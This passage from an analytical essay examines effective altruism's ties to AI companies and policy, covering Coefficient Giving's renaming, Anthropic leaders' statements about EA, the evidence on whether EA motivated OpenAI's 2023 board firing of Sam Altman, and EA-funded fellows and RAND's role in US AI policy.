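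Defenders should also be careful when counting the experts who agree with them. If one donor chose 20 researchers partly because they were worried, their agreement does not count as 20 separate warnings. Defenders have a stronger case when they cite evidence that a hostile reader can check, such as the logs of a break-in, which show the same thing whoever publishes them. An estimate of the chance of extinction depends on the judgment of the expert who made it.

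### Olvera's loud minority

Abi Olvera, who attended effective altruism's 2017 conference in California, argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the public now judges the whole movement by its loudest minority. Olvera writes that most of the movement "looks nothing like the headlines" and lists projects that few critics mention, such as removing lead from paint and turmeric, testing sewage for new diseases, and banning the pesticides most often used for suicide in poor farming countries.

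Olvera makes the same argument about AI safety. Most people Olvera knows in the field work on narrow problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and many would rather not have the label "AI safety". The loud wing thinks AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity, the view of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, found that book's arguments disappointing.

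Olvera's estimate of who is in the minority comes from personal acquaintance, and a former diplomat who works on policy may know the calmer people. An anonymous survey of AI safety staff would be a better guide. Drawing the line at a 50% chance of human extinction may also make the majority sound milder than it is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% counts as a moderate, but most voters would find that estimate shocking.

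The essay's most damaging passage for the movement is an aside about honesty, in which Olvera suspects, after many conversations, that more people in the loud wing see a real but smaller chance of disaster and "convey certainty to spur action". Sacks accuses effective altruists of exaggerating to gain favourable rules for a company, whereas Olvera thinks some of them exaggerate because they are frightened and want people to act. That is a better motive, but the exaggeration misinforms legislators in both cases.

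Olvera also thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who care about AI but have no interest in effective altruism. That is probably true of the people, but the funding has not separated as much. Olvera points out that Coefficient Giving funds much of the dull technical work.

### Grants that anyone can read

Coefficient Giving was also the first large funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. Olvera links to the funder's own claim that its grantees led successful campaigns for housing laws in New York and California. Much as with its AI grants, the foundation paid people to study a policy and argue for it, and elected politicians decided. Foundations of every political leaning do this. Someone who objects to the method should also object to the housing grants, and should prefer a funder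 that publishes its grants to one that does not.

That defends the practice but doesn't address its scale. In housing policy, builders, tenants' groups, homeowners and city governments all have their own money and opinions, while in AI safety one donor paid for much of the early field. Legislators can see from a published grant who paid for an expert, but disclosure doesn't provide them with another expert who would have disagreed.

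Publication has also become less complete. Coefficient Giving wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts, and even wrote openly about the possible downsides of new hires, but that "radical transparency didn't scale well" as it grew. It has replaced its central grants database with a page for each fund, which shows featured grants and names contributing donors only if they agree. Publishing every interview was perhaps too much to expect of an organisation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but a full list of grants and donors is a reasonable expectation, and the claim that EA-linked money works in the open depends on one.

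### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, about a month after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Its leadership had already debated a new name in February, which suggests that the dispute did not prompt the idea.

Coefficient Giving gave several reasons for the change:

- It had started out mainly as outsourced staff for Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and many people still treated the two as one. It now raised money from other donors too, including more than $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning.
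- People often confused it with better-known organisations.
- Many of its own staff felt that "Open" no longer fitted, partly because it had become less transparent.
- In the new name, "Co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness.

The organisation's official explanation for changing its name does not list effective altruism among the reasons. A wish to escape the association after FTX's collapse may have played some part, and the organisation would be unlikely to admit that in an official explanation. But the old name did not mention effective altruism either, so dropping it hid nothing. The same page also restates the beliefs about foreigners and animals that the organisation's critics dislike most, which a funder trying to disguise itself would probably have left out.

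### Anthropic's denials

The hostile Pirate Wires essay *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) claims that scandals, especially FTX's, led many effective altruists to renounce the name. Critics most often suspect Anthropic's leaders of this.

Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism for a 2025 article on Anthropic. "I don't identify with that terminology," she said. She added that she was not the expert on it, but her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization". According to Curi and Caputo, Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

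Some of the sharpest criticism came from effective altruists themselves. On 30 March 2025, burner2 (2025), a pseudonymous member of the movement's online forum, compared the Wired quotations with the public record in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which would put him among the 64 who joined in its first year. Askell was the 67th. Zachary Robinson, who now speaks for the movement in the press, was then a member of the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic in January, and the company had not announced the hire when Fortune (2025) asked about it.

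Nobody else can refute her statement about what she identifies with, and people are free to drop a label. Her remark about expertise may be sincere, but it is strange coming from someone married to GiveWell's co-founder. Her description of the term as "outdated" is the hardest to defend, because effective altruists were still using the name for their conferences, forum and survey. Her wedding website was warmer about the movement in 2017, but she may have changed her mind in the eight years that followed.

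Askell's answer is similarly misleading, because a reader who knew nothing else would picture an ordinary technology company with a few effective altruists on staff. Scribner notes that Time found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave a more accurate description in the forum discussion, writing that the company has far more of the movement's character than almost any other large firm, but far less than an actual EA organisation.

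The same employee partly defended the two women, arguing that a reporter who searches everything a person has said for the most embarrassing line will usually find one, and that two short quotations are not a full account of anybody's views. Other commenters thought it unkind to use a wedding website as evidence. Since FTX collapsed, accepting the effective altruist label has also invited questions about Bankman-Fried, and by 2026 it invited attacks from the Pentagon.

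Those are reasons to keep an answer short, but they don't explain why it had to mislead. A short, honest answer was available, such as the one suggested in the forum post, "many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles." Daniela Amodei has since come closer to that, comparing herself to someone who shares some of a political ideology's ideas without belonging to the party.

The post also warned that evasion on a small matter made its author trust Anthropic less to be honest when the stakes were higher. This goes a little far, because people are often vaguer about their social circle than about their work, and outsiders can check a safety report in ways they can't check someone's identity. Still, Anthropic asks the public to believe its reports about dangerous systems that only its staff can fully examine, so it has more to lose from a misleading answer than most companies do. Most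 of the people who noticed this one were friendly to the company.

### Belief, membership and money

Much of the argument over Anthropic comes from treating three ties to effective altruism as one. A person can share effective altruists' beliefs, belong to their community, or take their money, and can do any one of these without the others.

The blogger Andy Masley defends effective altruism by separating belief in its ideas from membership in its community. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) says he can talk at length about the philosopher Quine without guaranteeing that any group of Quine's admirers will be professional or safe to be around. He wants to promote effective altruism's ideas the same way, without vouching for everyone who shares them. Accepting funding doesn't imply belief either, since a university laboratory may take a grant from Coefficient Giving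 because it needs computers.

| Tie | Good evidence of it | Charge it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What people argue, and what they do with their own money | That they undervalue living people or would accept replacement by AI |
| Membership | Pledges, conferences, jobs at EA organisations | That they act together, or protect their friends |
| Money | Grants, salaries, shares | That they have a conflict of interest |

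Anthropic's leaders have mostly denied membership, which leaves the other two ties largely unaddressed. Dario Amodei's early pledge is evidence of both belief and membership, but it is 16 years old and concerned poverty, not AI. It supports calling him an early member, not a founder. The co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth may reflect effective altruism, but it could also reflect a worry about concentrated wealth that many people outside the movement share. In January 2026, well after the co-founders made the promise, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to Fortune (2026).

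Torres treats all three ties as one when calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization", which overstates the connection. The company sells software to businesses, and many of its employees presumably came for the work or the pay. Askell's remark understates the connection by treating the beliefs and the early investors as background. Williams's complaint that the movement has grown too close to AI companies is mainly about money, and it would still apply if everyone at Anthropic sincerely gave up the label.

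A witness who has earned EA-linked salaries for ten years can truthfully answer no to "Are you an effective altruist?", so a senator learns little by asking. It would be better to ask who has paid the witness for the past five years and whether the witness owns shares in an AI company, because other people can check those answers.

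## Whether effective altruism caused the firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, and within days investors and journalists were blaming effective altruism. This accusation is easier to test than most others against the movement because it concerns one decision by four named people, three of whom have since testified about it under oath.

### What the board could do

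OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donations could cover, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company that could pay investors a capped return. The nonprofit's board kept control of that company, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of a book by the journalist Karen Hao in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Microsoft and other investors had billions of dollars at stake but did not choose the directors.

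The charter let the board halt OpenAI's work on AGI. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the journalist Casey Newton recalls that less than two months before the firing, he asked one director, Helen Toner, on stage whether she would ever use that power, and she avoided the question.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later told a jury that a nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. He said that one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and that they may dismiss him if they decide he is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Elon Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is fairly ordinary law. The board had the authority to fire Altman, although some people called the firing a coup.

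The board had shrunk during 2023 after Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, a technology executive close to Musk, left and the remaining directors had not agreed on replacements. Six directors remained: three who worked at OpenAI (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three from outside the company (Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora).

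### From the firing to the return

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The next day Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula One race. Sutskever told him he was fired, and Altman asked how he could help.

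Brockman, whom the others had left out of that call, learned shortly afterwards that he had lost his board seat, and he resigned from the company the same day. The only reason the board's announcement gave was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that OpenAI would not say what Altman had not been candid about.

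On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from "malfeasance" or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a text exchange with Altman, Murati described the situation as "directionally very bad."

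By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Fortune (2026) reported that he later testified he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

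The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and he returned as chief executive the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

### The case for blaming the movement

Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if Altman's firing was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Fortune (2023) quoted him and the technology writer James Ball, who began his criticism of OpenAI's management structure under the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* described Altman and Microsoft as outmanoeuvring "the effective altruists on the board", and the headline of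 The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* made the charge in religious terms.

Some of these people had little patience for the nonprofit structure. Vinod Khosla, one of the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm, told a conference shortly before the firing that people worry too much about structure. When the aim is to change the world, he asked, "who freaking cares?" Semafor noted that within days the value of his shares was in doubt.

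The donor Jaan Tallinn said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them.

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) made the most detailed early accusation, arguing that "a tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked the company. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy while it expanded its annual grants from $10 million to more than $200 million, and had spoken at EA conferences. She later took over the OpenAI board seat that Holden Karnofsky had received with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Her employer, a Georgetown University centre, had started with nearly $100 million from Open Philanthropy. McCauley sat with William MacAskill on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. She and Toner were also on the board of the Centre for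 the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

In the week of the firing, the news site VentureBeat asked OpenAI about its board's ties to effective altruism. "None of our board members are effective altruists," a spokesman replied. The Daily Beast considered that claim debunked, and it was false if it meant that no director had ties to the movement. The spokesman may have meant only that no director used the label, which Anthropic's leaders later disclaimed too. But his answer omitted that one director helped run the movement's main British charity.

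OpenAI had denied a connection between effective altruism and the firing, but its lawyers later suggested one in litigation. In 2025, one of them, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever under oath about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's link to Karnofsky, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, and the Amodeis' positions at Anthropic.

The Daily Beast's evidence about the other directors is much weaker. It claimed that every director who remained after the firing had tacit or explicit links to the movement, but it offered no evidence for D'Angelo, and for Sutskever it cited only his fear of superintelligent AI, including a story that he had once burned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" machine. Altman also worried publicly about AI's existential dangers, so sharing that worry is not evidence that someone was part of the alleged plot.

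### Four votes out of six

| Director | Position | EA tie that critics named | Signed the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown | Former Open Philanthropy employee | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Board of Effective Ventures UK | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI chief scientist | None, only his beliefs about AI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | None | Yes |
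| Greg Brockman | OpenAI president | None | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI chief executive | None | No |

Four of the six board members voted to remove Altman, the smallest possible majority. If any of the four had refused, the board would have split three to three and Altman would presumably have kept his job. Toner's and McCauley's votes were therefore necessary, but so were those of Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had no known ties to effective altruism. Anyone who attributes the firing to effective altruism has to explain why these two also voted to remove him.

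The majority was also new. With nine directors, a dismissal would have needed five votes, so these four could not have removed Altman on their own. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this happened because several directors left for different reasons. Zilis, for example, left after Musk founded a rival AI company. Nobody has shown that effective altruists arranged any of these departures.

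Effective altruism did contribute indirectly. Open Philanthropy's grant had opened the board seat that Toner later filled, and she did not depend on Altman for her job or her standing. Sutskever needed colleagues with that independence, but someone independent from outside the movement, such as a retired judge, would have served as well.

D'Angelo may have had his own reasons for wanting Altman out. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least excluding him from some of its business, in a disagreement connected with Quora. This is at most a possible motive, but it deserves as much weight as guesses about Toner's philosophy, and it attracted far less attention.

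### The paper and the attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023, Toner and colleagues published an academic paper that criticised OpenAI for adding to the hype around AI and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot until after ChatGPT came out. Altman told her she had harmed OpenAI. Toner told the board she wished she had phrased parts of the paper better, and explained that she had been writing for academics.

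Altman then approached other directors individually about replacing Toner. According to the New Yorker, some of them compared what he had told them and concluded that he had misrepresented colleagues as supporting her removal. The New York Times later reported that he had wrongly said that McCauley wanted Toner removed. A person who knew Altman's side told the New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

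This explanation fits the timing well. If Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman, the board was split three to three. Removing Toner would have given those three a majority on a five-member board, allowing them to appoint whomever they liked. Directors who already distrusted Altman had a reason to act before that happened. If Altman did misquote one director to another, that was also a new example of the behavior they complained about.

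Sutskever's reaction to Toner's article fits badly with the theory that an EA faction fired Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he found the article strange and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. So one of the four people who dismissed Altman had recently been willing to dismiss Toner, partly because she had praised the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism.

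The quarrel over the paper cannot fully explain the firing, because Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

### The messages about effective altruists

According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's leaders and staff had grown worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". A jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud earlier that month. Two days before the firing, executives discussed the problem in an online chat that included Sutskever, and one wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning that it should distance itself further from the movement.

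Some observers inferred that these messages changed Sutskever's mind by convincing him that the complaint about the paper was a pretext and that Altman's allies meant to remove the EA-linked directors from the board. That could explain why he acted in mid-November, but not why he wanted to act in the first place, since he said he had wanted to for at least a year by then.

If the inference is right, effective altruism helped cause the firing, but in almost the opposite sense to the one Armstrong meant. The executives' eagerness to get rid of the movement, rather than any director's devotion to it, would have set off the firing.

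### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025, in a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman and the company. He described a 52-page memo he had written for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. They had asked for it after he told them his concerns. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether he had screenshots. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought firing Altman was the right response.

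Ilya Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

This account complicates critics' claim that effective altruism caused the firing, because the complaint came from Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. 97.9 WEVE reported that he later testified in court that he had talked with Murati, another executive, about removing Altman "for a long time". Toner also described Sutskever's approach to the board as a starting point, according to Global News.

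The memo's treatment of Anthropic's founders also suggests that Sutskever was not acting for effective altruism. He faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright. Someone acting for effective altruism would probably not have complained that Altman was too soft on Amodei.

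The memo was poorly investigated. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her story that Altman had lost his earlier job as head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator for similar behaviour. She had heard it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap whether it was true. He also didn't speak to several other people whose experiences he described, and testified that it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

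Under questioning about one episode, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review or whether Altman had opposed the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he called the process that led to the firing rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience. These are serious criticisms of four directors who were about to remove the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, but acting on unchecked complaints does not show that they were acting on an ideology.

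### The call with Anthropic

The deposition also contains the best evidence for the critics' view. On the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

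During the same crisis, Toner angered OpenAI's staff by saying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. She was answering executives who had told the directors that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner's claim would be true, but he thought it was definitely not true then.

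A critic could reasonably connect the facts that a former Open Philanthropy employee had praised Anthropic in print, helped to fire the head of its main competitor, and then favoured giving Anthropic's leaders control of that competitor.

The order of events weakens the inference, however. Sutskever said that the proposal came after the dismissal and that he had heard only speculation that Anthropic had contacted any director that month. The board also urgently needed new leaders once the staff turned against it, and Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI well because they had worked there. If the board had fired Altman to bring about the merger, there would probably be messages about it from before 16 November. None has come to light, even though the lawsuit made thousands of pages of other private messages public.

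Toner's remark about the mission is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's founders deliberately created a board to put humanity's interests ahead of the company's. A director of such a board has to be able to imagine a case in which the company should close, whatever her views on charity. Sutskever's answer about whether November 2023 was such a case is more convincing than Toner's.

### What witnesses told the court

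Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had given $38 million to support, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to make Altman look dishonest. They used testimony from all the main participants in the firing except D'Angelo.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and said she was not surprised, because the board was used to knowing little. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) points out that she had told some of this story in a podcast in 2024. So she did not invent it for Musk's trial, though by then, six months after losing her board seat, she already had a reputation to defend.

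McCauley listed three kinds of concern: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Their accounts alone would be weak evidence, since people publicly accused of a plot will naturally offer a better reason for what they did. But people with no known ties to the movement supported those accounts. Zilis, who had left the board months before the firing and whose loyalty was to Musk, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without its knowledge. Murati complained that Altman would tell one colleague something and the next "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had put many of her criticisms of his management in writing in a document dated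 September 2022, and she told the court her concerns were "completely management related".

Sutskever's testimony is even more valuable because it ran against his own interests. He still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he assumed the company was paying for his lawyers.

According to The Mendocino Voice, when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman had misled or deceived them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree.

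An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict settled Musk's complaint about the charity but did not decide whether Altman had deceived his directors or why they fired him.

Concern about AI's dangers appears throughout the testimony. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior did not help with "any grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among such goals. McCauley feared that the board was losing control of the for-profit company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Directors who expect a product to transform the world will probably tolerate less dishonesty from whoever runs it, and effective altruists are more likely than most people to expect this of AI. But Sutskever expected it too, as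 did OpenAI's founders when they wrote its mission.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024. After dozens of interviews, the lawyers attributed the decision to a "loss of trust" between Altman and the old board. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust or how it had led to the dismissal. Taylor said the new directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman rejoined the board.

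The finding agrees with what the old board had said in November and with the later testimony, and it does not mention a philosophical dispute. But OpenAI published only a summary, and the people who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal that reinstated Altman. Zilis testified that her biggest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

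The new board's confidence in Altman is also poor evidence that the old board had no good reason to fire him. Directors could have believed everything in Sutskever's memo and still decided to keep him, because by March 2024 it was well known that most of the staff would leave if he did. Murati, despite her complaints, still said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without his return.

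### Ties, votes and silence

Whether the ties existed is easy to answer. They did, anybody could have looked them up, and OpenAI's spokesman was wrong to suggest otherwise.

Whether they moved the votes depends on what other people would have done in the same seats. Suppose that two directors with no link to effective altruism had heard the same complaints from Sutskever, and that each had a 90% chance of voting for removal. If they decided independently, both would have done so 81% of the time, and the ties would have made little difference. If each had only a 50% chance, both would have voted for removal 25% of the time, and the ties might have been decisive. (Directors who talk to each other tend to agree, so the real figures would be somewhat higher.)

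Nobody knows how much effective altruism influenced the firing, but D'Angelo's vote is a useful guide. He had no known tie to the movement, heard what Toner and McCauley heard, and voted as they did. Schizer's evidence also suggests that an ordinary nonprofit director could have made the same choice, since he considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to withhold complete and reliable information from the board. But an ordinary director might have hired a law firm or warned Altman first, and a strong fear of AI could have made those steps seem too slow. So far, no message, memo or testimony shows that such fear influenced Toner or McCauley more than Sutskever.

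The claim that effective altruism caused the firing spread much more because of the board's silence than because of any evidence about the vote. The board's statement accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example. Lightcap then ruled out misconduct and Shear ruled out a "specific disagreement on safety", but neither gave another explanation. Platformer observed at the time that these statements together all but exonerated Altman, and that the directors had let him become the hero of the story. People wanted a motive, and they found one in two directors' career ties to effective altruism.

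Shear's denial deserved more weight than it got. He had said that he wanted AI development slowed "from a 10 to a two", so he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive if the directors had told him of one. The Daily Beast quoted his views on AI as further proof of the ideology and did not mention his denial.

The directors were less free to explain themselves than it seemed from outside, because their case came largely from two executives and neither would defend it. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever, the other executive, had changed sides by the Monday after the firing.

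VentureBeat's question and the executives' chat both came before the firing was public, so the board's silence did not create the suspicion. Platformer argued that the directors could never have won against such a popular chief executive, however well they explained themselves. But they could have described how they learned of ChatGPT's release without breaking anyone's confidence, which would have given reporters a complaint about Altman to check. Instead, most of the details came out in court more than two years later.

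## Whether funded staff and think tanks changed government policy

The claim that effective altruists took over AI policy in Washington is harder to check than the reasons for Sam Altman's firing. Four people voted to fire Altman, and three of them later explained why under oath. Many more people shape a government policy, and its drafters rarely have to testify about where the wording came from.

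Much of the evidence comes from Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology lobby for Politico. Between October and December 2023, he published a series of articles on who was paying for AI expertise in Washington. He wrote about the Horizon fellows, congressional fellows funded by companies, and the role of RAND, a large think tank, in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. He also reported a warning from Congress to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

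### What would count as proof

A donor who pays someone to work near a policy has not necessarily changed it. To show that the money mattered, a critic would need evidence of:

- **Access:** someone with the donor's support took part in making the policy.
- **Changed text:** particular words or decisions in the policy came from that person.
- **A counterfactual:** without the money, the government would probably have done something else.

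Suppose a senator already wants to limit chip exports to China and takes on a donor-funded fellow who understands chips. The fellow has access to the senator and drafts the bill, but the funding made much difference only if nobody else in the office could have written a similar one. Either way, the arrangement isn't improper in itself, since offices take fellows for their expertise.

### From grant to desk

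In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how its fellowships work. Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how Washington works. Fellows then talk with possible hosts, and if both agree on a match, Horizon pays for the fellow to work full-time in a government office or think tank for a year or two. Most fellows in 2023 had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates received $70,000.

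Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot says he ran it independently from the start. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine's account differs slightly. According to The New American, he said Horizon's founders began as "consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own organisation. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

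Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors they don't have to name, so the EA-linked share is at least 39% and could be much higher.

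Politico found more than a dozen fellows at work in October 2023, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists many of their offices. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's committee had recently seen plans for licensing AI developers. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

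Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". The researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would protect a few large firms in the funder's network. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico that EA-linked funders had carried out "an epic infiltration", a phrase that VentureBeat repeated in early 2024.

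Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He said fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. One fellow helped run the government's free Covid test programme, and some worked on auditing AI tools for equity, which is similar to the work the movement's left-wing critics want more of.

Stretton's wording is inaccurate, because a foundation paid for the fellows, although its main donor had invested in an AI company. Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is also too strong, because Horizon lists its fellows on its website. But Zwetsloot's answer does not address how fellows are selected. A programme that recruits people who already agree with its donors does not need to tell them what to think. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology. A survey of successful and rejected applicants would show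 whether their opinions differ.

### The fellows two years later

A November 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows from the nonprofit, Horizon, in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows. An unnamed source close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

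The newspaper's best example concerns Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support controls on chip exports, so the bill fits what critics would expect. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

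That case establishes only access. Banks had also wanted a harder line on China for years, which weakens any claim that funded staff changed his position. The newspaper found somewhat better evidence in Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls", and another studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Both therefore worked on policies that their funder cared about, but the profiles don't identify any clause that either of them changed.

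### RAND and the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts and had been especially involved in the order's fourth section, which dealt with the safety and security of the most powerful AI models. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the report in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

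Matheny told his staff at an internal meeting days before the signing that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described its role more modestly, saying in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) that RAND exists to do research on important topics and share that research. Cruz complained that the spokesman had reduced RAND's work to initial recommendations for some provisions.

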